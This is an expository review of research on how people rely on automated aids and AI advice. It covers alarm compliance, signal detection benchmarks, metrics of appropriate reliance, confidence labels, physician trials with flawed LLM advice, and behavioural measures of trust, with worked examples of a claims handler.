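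Several experiments support the view that people's responses to alarms and to silence are independent. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), Chancey and colleagues had 88 people fly a simulator while responding to a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The false alarm rate affected compliance with alarms but not reliance on silence. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people did a tracking task and used an aid that searched images for threats, with immediate feedback. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently, in line with the predictive value of each.

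Wickens and Colcombe compared two versions of a cockpit collision warning, both about 75% reliable. The first made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the second made four false alarms for every miss. The second therefore had a lower positive predictive value (72% versus 78%) but a higher negative predictive value (82% versus 71%). Student pilots complied less with the second version but did better at the flying task. This fits the view that operators respond separately to alarms and to silence. It would also fit if the extra false alarms slightly reduced pilots' reliance on silence, but the benefit of fewer misses outweighed that effect.

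*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. In it, 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one kind of error or the other. Both kinds reduced trust by similar amounts, but people complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms.

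*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) describes the same experiment in more detail. The imperfect aids were 70% reliable, and the similar loss of trust appeared on both the Jian and Chancey questionnaires, including the separate ratings of performance, process and purpose. Trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance on silence. One operator may therefore be slow to answer alarms while another with the same trust score is unwilling to accept silence. Yamani notes that error rates of around 30% are unrealistically high for this kind of aviation.

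The drone experiment shows that false alarms mainly affect how operators respond to alarms, and misses mainly affect how they respond to silence. Few researchers doubt this, and it does not settle the dispute, because each kind of error could still have a smaller effect on the other response. The experiments that found such spillover from false alarms often measured something other than simple response rates, such as tracking error or a shift from unaided performance. An employer who wants to know the effect of false alarms should therefore look at operators' other work as well as how many alarms they answer.

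### Comparing operators with an ideal user

Operators usually have their own evidence. A baggage screener sees the X-ray image as well as the aid's output, and should sometimes overrule the aid. Researchers judge how well people combine the two by comparing their performance with that calculated for a statistically ideal user with the same aid and eyesight.

The calculation uses signal detection theory, which treats a yes/no judgement as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the person says yes. The theory separates where people set the cutoff from how well they can tell the two kinds of case apart. It measures the latter, their sensitivity, as

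*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means guessing. For someone who favours neither answer, a *d*′ of 2 means being right 84% of the time, and a *d*′ of 3 means 93%.

An ideal user adjusts her cutoff according to the aid's answer. She should need less evidence to answer yes when the aid gives a yes, and more when it gives a no. The size of the shift depends on the aid's predictive value. Suppose the two answers are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the aid is right 93% of the time. The odds that any given verdict is right are then 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. She should overrule it only if her own evidence favours the other answer by more than that.

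Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to this ideal. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. Each person completed 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, after practising both. The researchers told participants the aid's accuracy and, after every trial, whether their answer was right.

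On average, people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. But the aid by itself was right 93% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. An ideal user of the aid with the same eyesight would have reached about 95%.

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's sensitivity with the predictions of seven strategies. The last column below gives the predicted *d*′ minus the actual *d*′, so a positive number means people did worse than the strategy would have.

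| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted minus actual *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages her own evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal cutoffs | Shifts her cutoff by the ideal amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Says no only if she and the aid both say no | +0.46 |
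| Best decides | Always follows whichever of the two is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | When they disagree, follows the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | When they disagree, follows either at random | −0.27 |

Tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed was the only strategy that would have done clearly worse than people did. Probability matching came closest to people's overall performance, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it to forecast roughly how much an aid will help. But people were probably not using that strategy, because their answers leaned towards the aid's verdict much less than they would have under probability matching.

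To use either of the two weighting strategies, a person needs to know how strong the aid's evidence is. In two of the experiments, the aid showed a number with each verdict, and participants knew that a higher number meant the verdict was more likely to be right. They did no better than people who saw only the verdict. There was little sign that they used the numbers at all, even to follow the aid when its number was high and trust their own eyes when it was low. Awarding points for right answers made no clear difference either.

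One explanation is that people shift their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley estimate that the shifts were about half the ideal size. People should have overruled the aid only when the image favoured the other colour by odds of at least 13 to 1, but they did so at between 3 and 4 to 1, as if the aid were right about 77% of the time.

This puts behaviour in the same units as reliability, which a trust questionnaire does not do. However, it does not directly measure what people believed about the aid. Someone who knew that the aid was right 93% of the time but overestimated her own eyesight would behave in the same way. The calculation also assumes that people shift a cutoff. Another model fitted the data equally well. In that model, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and the share varies from person to person, from almost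 none to almost all. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the cutoff model because they think it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

Other work suggests that the problem is not specific to coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people looking for knives in X-ray images made similarly poor use of a 93% reliable aid. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. A general inability to combine two opinions is therefore unlikely to fully explain the problem.

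### Better aids, less efficient use

People use good aids less efficiently than poor ones. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but people came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid.

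People used the 60% aid efficiently, but this does not show that they had judged it well. The odds that its verdict is correct are only 1.5 to 1, so an ideal user almost ignores it, and a person who gives every aid too little weight will be nearly right. At 96%, the odds are 24 to 1, and the same habit makes that person's use of the aid much less efficient. Operator C, who estimated every aid's accuracy at 75%, had the same problem.

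Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, confirmed the pattern with 127 participants and also varied the difficulty of the task. People fell short of the ideal in every condition, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people don't rely more on an aid when it improves or when they need it more, and that this substantially reduces their accuracy.

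These results seem to contradict the Royal Majesty case, in which the officers followed a usually reliable receiver without question. This could be because the officers had other duties and had to go out of their way to consult the Loran-C, while the people in these experiments had one task and looked at every image. The aid's accuracy was also fixed in the experiments. In a workplace, an aid that is right 93% of the time this month may become less accurate next month, and an operator who still relies partly on her own judgement is more likely to notice. The ideal user in these experiments has no reason to allow for such a change, so all such caution counts as inefficiency in the comparison.

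### What the comparison requires

All of these measures need a yes/no signal. An aid that drafts a report or recommends one of several treatments gives more than a yes/no answer, so neither predictive value describes its advice.

They also need many trials under stable conditions. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, sets out the formulas for ideal use, which require the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, the base rate of signals, and the operator's sensitivity without the aid. To measure that sensitivity, an employer would have to take the aid away for long enough to see how the operator performs alone. The formulas also assume that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is rarely true of real alarms, though a researcher who knows how harmful each one is can adjust the cutoffs.

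An experiment with many trials may still have few of the kind being measured. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the aid with false alarms was silent in only 8 of the 80 trials, so the 92% agreement with silence in the group using it is based on 64 responses from eight people.

Finally, someone must check whether each alarm and each silence was right. Without this information, a compliance rate does not distinguish good judgement from habit, and an approval rate for an AI agent's requests has the same weakness. Alarms are easier to check because people usually investigate them. Silences are harder because a missed fault may go unnoticed until it causes damage, and it may never be traced back to the aid. In the example of the 1,000 machines, an employer who inspected 100 randomly chosen machines with no alarm would have a 54% chance of finding no fault. The employer could then conclude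 that silence was always safe, even though the aid had missed one fault in ten.

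## Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many AI tools answer the same question as the operator. For example, a claims handler has to decide whether an insurance claim needs investigating, and her tool gives its own yes or no. By the usual definition, her reliance is appropriate if she accepts the tool's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. To measure this, a researcher needs to know what the handler would have decided without the tool.

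In the standard two-step design, the operator studies a case and records an answer, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance from people's decisions, and 20 of them had people answer in two or more steps.

Suppose the handler judges 200 claims this way, and an audit later establishes the right answer to each. Her first answer matches the AI's on 120 claims, and on 110 of those they are both right. They disagree on the other 80. Because the question is yes or no, exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 60 of these cases and the handler in 20. After seeing the advice, she switches to the AI's answer in 42 of the 60 cases where it is right, and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong.

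Her first answers were right on 130 of the 200 claims (65%) and her final answers on 160 (80%). The AI was right on 170 (85%).

### Agreement and switching

The two simplest measures are

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers

switch fraction = answers switched to the AI's ÷ initial disagreements

The handler's agreement fraction is (120 + 54) ÷ 200 = 87%, and her switch fraction is 54 ÷ 80 = 67.5%. The agreement fraction is hard to interpret because it includes the 120 claims on which the advice changed nothing. If she had ignored the AI, her agreement fraction would still have been 60%.

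When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the AI's that the person moves after seeing the advice. If someone values a claim at £1,000, the AI suggests £1,400 and they settle on £1,300, they have moved £300 of a possible £400, so the weight is 0.75.

These measures describe how much people rely on AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that it is harder to measure whether they are right to do so. If all 54 of the handler's switches had been to right answers, her switch fraction would have been the same, but she would have got 74 of the 80 disagreements right instead of 50.

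*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) shows the same problem in real data. In its experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. When their initial answer differed from the AI's, those who had judged their score accurately switched to the AI's answer 53% of the time, and those who had underestimated it switched 50% of the time. Yet the underestimators got 72% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for the accurate judges.

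The underestimators' lead is partly an artefact of how He et al. grouped people. They subtracted each person's actual score from their estimate, so anyone who happened to do well was more likely to count as an underestimator. But the comparison still shows that two groups can switch equally often and have very different results.

### Three ways to classify a decision

Researchers judge whether reliance was appropriate by comparing the operator's first answer, the advice and the final answer with the truth. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three views on how to classify them. The second column of the table below shows how often each combination occurs among the handler's 200 claims.

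| First answer, advice, final answer | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 18 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 42 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
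| Right, wrong, wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 8 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | 110 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. In this view, following wrong advice is over-reliance, and not following right advice is under-reliance.

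*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the appropriateness view, also taken by 10 studies. It counts only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. Schemmer and colleagues object to the traditional view because a final answer can match the AI's by coincidence. For example, the handler and the AI were both wrong about 10 claims from the start. The traditional view classifies these as over-reliance, although she would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

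The other two studies used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is about how technology influences people's decisions and whether that influence helps or harms them. Its labels are easy to misread, since correcting a mistake by taking good advice is "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two views treat the same decision as appropriate.

Even researchers who agree on what over-reliance is may divide by different totals, and the choice can reverse the conclusion:

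| Divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 22 ÷ 30 = 73% | 18 ÷ 170 = 11% |
| Disagreements where the handler was right, or where the AI was right | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 18 ÷ 60 = 30% |
| All disagreements | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% | 18 ÷ 80 = 22.5% |

The handler's main problem is over-reliance in the first two rows but under-reliance in the last row, which uses the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. A published over-reliance rate is therefore of little use unless the paper also states its denominator.

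### The two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two numbers:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by taking right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The handler's relative AI reliance is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. Perfect reliance would score 1 on both.

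Readers need both ratios, because an operator can raise either one without any judgement. If she always follows the AI, her relative AI reliance is 1 and her relative self-reliance is 0. If she never follows it, the values are reversed. If she switches to its answer at random in a share *s* of disagreements, she should average *s* on the first ratio and 1 − *s* on the second. On yes/no questions, a sum above 1 therefore suggests that she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. The handler's ratios add up to 1.10, so she is only slightly better than random. She got 50 of the 80 disagreements right, while switching at random in 67.5% of them would have got her 47 right on average.

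Some researchers combine the ratios into one number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways to improve people's reliance on language models, divides the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. The handler's result is 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or 1.17. A result of 1 would mean she accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate. The number can be misleading when people rarely accept advice. A colleague who accepted right advice in 6 of the 60 cases and wrong advice in 1 of the 20 would have a result of 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2, which is better than the handler's. But he would get only 25 of the 80 disagreements right, half as many as she did.

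Reading the ratios together also helps in judging whether an intervention works. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The ranges of uncertainty were wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall). This pattern would appear if examples just made people more willing to accept any advice, good or bad.

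*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar with written explanations. The explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will improve the overall rate.

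Each ratio also uses only a fraction of the cases. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI gave wrong advice on two of the six questions in each batch, so a participant's relative self-reliance for that batch was based on at most two answers. It could not be measured for a participant who initially got both of those questions wrong.

Such small numbers make changes over time hard to interpret. Between the two batches, some participants in that experiment had a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated their score, average relative self-reliance then fell from 0.72 to 0.30, and accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made these people feel superior to the AI. However, people selected partly for doing well on six questions will usually do worse on the next six, even without a tutorial.

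### A rational user with the same information

The handler got 50 of the 80 disagreements right. She would have got 60 right by following the AI every time, but her relative self-reliance would have fallen to zero. A manager who saw that she held firm in only 8 of the 20 cases where she was right might still tell her to be more sceptical of the AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads to contradictions. If people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several experiments with that result, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

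The usual definition counts unavoidable errors against the operator, as does Henrique and Santos's measure of miscalibration. Fok and Weld, whom Guo and colleagues cite, call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on how well the person and the AI could be expected to do.

Guo and colleagues start with the reliance level:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's first answer)

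On yes/no questions this equals the switch fraction, so the handler's is 67.5%. They then compare the operator's score with that of a rational decision-maker, who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. If *H* is the score from the person's answer, *A* is the score from the AI's, and *v* is everything the decision-maker can see about the case, then

rational baseline = max(E[*H*], E[*A*])

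rational benchmark = E[max(E[*H* | *v*], E[*A* | *v*])]

For the baseline, the decision-maker picks the better source overall, either the person or the AI, and follows it in every case. For the benchmark, she follows, in each case, whichever source is more likely to be right about it. The difference in expected value between the two, called the value of rational complementation, is the most anyone can gain by combining the person and the AI instead of using the better one alone.

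To calculate the handler's benchmark, suppose that 60 of the 80 disagreements are about car accidents and 20 are about water damage. The AI is right in 55 of the car claims but only 5 of the water claims, and the handler can see which kind of claim she has. A rational user would follow the AI on car claims, getting 55 right, and keep her own answer on water claims, getting 15 right. The benchmark is therefore 70, the baseline is 60, and the value of combining the handler's judgment with the AI's is 10 cases.

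The rational user switches in 60 of the 80 cases, so the appropriate reliance level is 75%. The handler switches in only 67.5%, so she relies on the AI too little, the opposite of what her low relative self-reliance suggested. The rational user still accepts 5 wrong pieces of advice and rejects 5 right ones, so the rational user's relative AI reliance is 55 ÷ 60 = 0.92 and relative self-reliance is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. No one with the same information could reliably score 1 on both.

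### Splitting the loss

The handler falls 20 cases short of the benchmark. She may have switched too rarely, or in the wrong cases. To distinguish these problems, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score a rational user could expect while switching exactly as often as the operator did. They call this the mis-reliant rational benchmark.

With 54 switches to make, a rational user would use them all on car claims:

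- 54 car claims on which she follows the AI: 54 × 55/60 = 49.5 right
- 6 car claims on which she keeps her own answer: 6 × 5/60 = 0.5 right
- 20 water claims on which she keeps her own answer: 15 right

The total is 65. The loss from switching too rarely is therefore 70 − 65 = 5 cases, and the loss from switching in the wrong ones is 65 − 50 = 15. Guo and colleagues divide both by the value of combining the person and the AI, which makes experiments on different tasks comparable:

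reliance loss = (70 − 65) ÷ 10 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (65 − 50) ÷ 10 = 1.5

The two losses add up to 2. A total above 1 means the operator would have done better by always using the better source, in this case the AI.

A high discrimination loss would arise if, for example, the handler switched in 41 of the 60 car claims (68%) and 13 of the 20 water claims (65%), treating the two kinds of claim almost alike. The obvious remedy is to teach her that the AI is poor at water damage. General encouragement to trust it more would help much less. If she raised her reliance level to 75% by switching in 6 more cases at random, she would gain only about 2 cases on average. The reliance loss is larger, at 5 cases, because it measures what a perfect chooser would gain from switching more often.

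The appropriate reliance level can therefore be the wrong target for a real operator. If the handler followed the AI every time, she would be over-relying under Guo and colleagues' definition, because 100% is more than 75%. Her reliance loss would double to 1, but her discrimination loss would fall to zero, and she would get 10 more cases right than she does now. Until she learns to tell the two kinds of claim apart, she does best by following the AI every time.

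### What the reanalysis changed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, and in each case it changed or added to the original conclusions.

In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Lai and Tan found that people did better as the AI gave them more help, and best when they saw both its answer and its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that participants in every condition they analysed would have done better by always following the AI. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the score from always following the AI, so even a perfect user would have gained little by using their own judgement. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together.

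Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of the important words, but a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was likely to do better than they would. But the figure was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could have done that.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than the ideal user would, but this lowered their performance very little, and nearly all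 of their shortfall came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. If that is right, explanations should be designed to help people recognise the questions the AI is likely to get wrong, and persuading people to trust it less in general would achieve little.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original study found no clear difference in performance. But the baseline was slightly higher for those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, so the same score was a worse result for them. Guo and colleagues found that people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

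### What the framework assumes

That last result is a problem for the two-step design because it suggests that asking for a first answer changes how people use the advice. He and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which three treatments, one of them asking for an initial decision, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. An experiment that makes everyone answer first may therefore underestimate over-reliance in offices where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

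Without a recorded first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether an operator who agrees with the AI was persuaded by it. The framework also assumes that people consider both their own judgement and the advice before they decide. If an operator skips either step, her reliance level can still be measured, but it does not show how she weighs her own judgement against the advice.

Recording a first answer before showing the advice does not completely isolate the effect of the advice either, because someone who looks at a difficult claim again may change her mind without help. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how often this happens.

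The benchmark requires more information than the two ratios do. Researchers have to know how often the person and the AI are each right on every kind of case that the operator can distinguish. This was easy for the handler because there were only two kinds of claim. When every case is a different document, the researcher has to decide which cases count as alike, and the losses depend on that decision:

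| How the researcher groups the 80 disagreements | Benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 60 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Car claims and water claims | 70 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each claim in a group of its own | 80 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

If every claim is its own group, the ideal user in the calculation knows the answer to each one, which no real user could. If all the claims are in one group, the ideal user can't distinguish between cases, so the benchmark equals the baseline and calculating either loss requires dividing by zero.

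Guo and colleagues address this by calculating an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they assume the experiment's data give a complete and accurate picture. For the lower bound, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and choose the number of groups by testing the result on data they set aside. Their main results for the three experiments use the upper bound, which may credit the ideal user with knowledge that no participant had. They report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

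Dividing by the value of combining the two sources also makes the losses unstable when that value is small. If the handler's benchmark were 61 instead of 70, the value of combining would be 1 case, and a shortfall of only 11 cases would produce a total loss of 11. Reporting the losses in cases as well is safer in an experiment like Lai and Tan's, where the ideal user gains little from combining the two.

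The framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's. An operator who revises their valuation of a claim to £1,300 after the AI suggests £1,400 has chosen neither, and Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Operators often accept only part of a language model's advice, for example by keeping two paragraphs of a drafted report, correcting one and deleting another. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested their measures on tasks with a fixed right answer, where people either accept or reject the advice. The ratios and losses can't be calculated when nobody knows the right answer.

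The AI's task also sometimes differs from the operator's. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of AI for clinicians often fail to capture when it is useful to them. They want researchers to look beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. For example, an AI might estimate a patient's risk of infection, while the doctor has to decide which treatment to give. Even if she rejects the estimate, it could prompt her to order a useful test.

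The participants also limit what the evidence shows. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were crowd workers or other people without special expertise. An experienced claims handler may already know that water damage claims are difficult, but a crowd worker would have to discover this during the experiment. Seven of the 22 studies also used a simulated AI.

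### Misleading confidence labels

If the main problem is recognising which advice to accept, an AI could help by showing how confident it is in each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the confidence shown is wrong in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

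Each piece of advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label fitted the answer on 8 puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on 7, where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Confidence was medium on the other 5. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

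Fregosi and colleagues report two measures of bias based on odds. Converted approximately into Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, they give:

| | Label fitted | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | About 0.6 (right advice, high confidence) | Below 0.2 (right advice, low confidence) |
| Relative self-reliance | About 0.9 (wrong advice, low confidence) | About 0.7 (wrong advice, high confidence) |

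Misleading labels therefore affected how often people accepted correct advice more than how often they rejected wrong advice. When the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, people whose own answer was wrong seldom adopted it. This reduced accuracy because people were usually wrong on their own. Based on the pilot, copying every AI answer would have raised accuracy by about 24 points, more than participants gained even when the labels were accurate.

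Every participant in the experiment saw the same AI, whose high and low confidence labels were misleading nearly half the time, so the experiment did not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Even a well-calibrated AI will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would call each of those wrong answers miscalibrated. Their results show how people respond to a label on a single answer, but not whether people would learn to ignore labels that were usually wrong.

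Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence label matched its correctness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch when it didn't. But people can sometimes recognise a puzzle's solution when they see it, which would also affect their ratings. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and there were only 7 or 8 of each kind, so one or two unusually hard puzzles could have changed the results noticeably.

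### Physicians given wrong advice

Training in the use of AI does not protect professionals from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

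Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice included errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

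These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the three with errors was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors did not affect participants who never consulted the model, the average loss among those who did was larger still.

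The researchers conclude that the errors caused automation bias. But the trial did not record what physicians thought before they saw the advice, so it cannot provide either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Some physicians in the second group may have given up a correct diagnosis because the model suggested another. Others may never have known the correct diagnosis, and may have done worse than the first group only because the model did not give it to them. Relying on the model harmed only the physicians who gave up a correct diagnosis. A third group working without AI would have helped to separate the two effects and shown whether advice with errors in half the cases was worse than no advice.

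Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

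The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This misleading start gave the radiologists some reason to expect later suggestions to be correct. Their accuracy may have fallen because of that reasonable expectation, as well as because they examined each image too little.

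## Checking behaviour and its relation to stated trust

An operator who doubts a system often looks at it more, checks more of its output and takes over sooner. Researchers who treat these actions as signs of trust call them behavioural proxies. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that nobody can observe trust directly. A proxy can track an operator from minute to minute without interrupting her, but every proxy also has causes other than trust.

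| Proxy | What researchers record | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | How often and how long the operator looks at the system or its raw data | More looking means less trust | Spare time, a display that catches the eye |
| Verification | Which sources the operator opens before accepting an output | More checking means less trust | Cheap checks, a rule that requires them, curiosity |
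| Response time | The delay between a prompt and the operator's action | Slow acceptance means less trust | A hard case, an interruption |
| Take-overs | How often the operator overrides the system or switches it off | More take-overs mean less trust | Confidence in her own skill, a wish to stay in practice |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating, brain activity | Arousal means less trust | Stress, effort, movement |

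Physiological signals are the hardest to interpret. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a researcher has to compare the recordings with something else to learn which patterns accompany trust. If the comparison is with a questionnaire, the EEG measure takes on the questionnaire's faults. If it is between working with a good aid and working with a bad one, the pattern may reflect surprise at errors rather than trust. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, left such signals out of its measures of trust because arousal is a better sign of stress than of trust.

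The evidence for eye movements is better. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments for NASA. People looked at an automated monitoring task less often when they rated its performance higher, but ratings of process and purpose showed no such link. This makes sense because an operator can see from a gauge whether the system is working, but not why its designers built it.

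Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking, and suggests that looking may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The average comes from only two studies, one with 35 people and one with 6. Weighting the studies by number of people gives −0.27. Even at −0.31, trust would account for only about 10% of the variation in looking.

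Patton left out an experiment by Pak and colleagues, in which 45 people could click to see more information before accepting or rejecting an aid's suggestion. Patton considered clicking a different kind of behaviour from glancing because it takes more effort. In the experiment, people who trusted the aid more tended to look up *more* information (a correlation of 0.35). Checking a language model's answer also takes effort, so the results for glances may not apply to it.

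Workload also affects how much people look at an automated task. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked at it less when they had more to do, but their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people with a heavier workload looked less and trusted the automation less. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data would have concluded in both cases that trust had risen.

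### How much checking is enough

Researchers call an operator complacent when she monitors automation too little. They have often inferred complacency from missed failures, but an operator who divides her attention sensibly will also miss some. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki therefore argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than an optimal sampler would.

Suppose an operator supervises a machine that develops a fault once in 100 hours on average. A check takes half a minute and always finds the fault if there is one. Each hour that a fault goes unnoticed adds 100 minutes of repair work. If she checks every *t* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for *t*/2 hours on average, so the cost in minutes per hour of operation is

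cost = *k*/*t* + λ*mt*/2.

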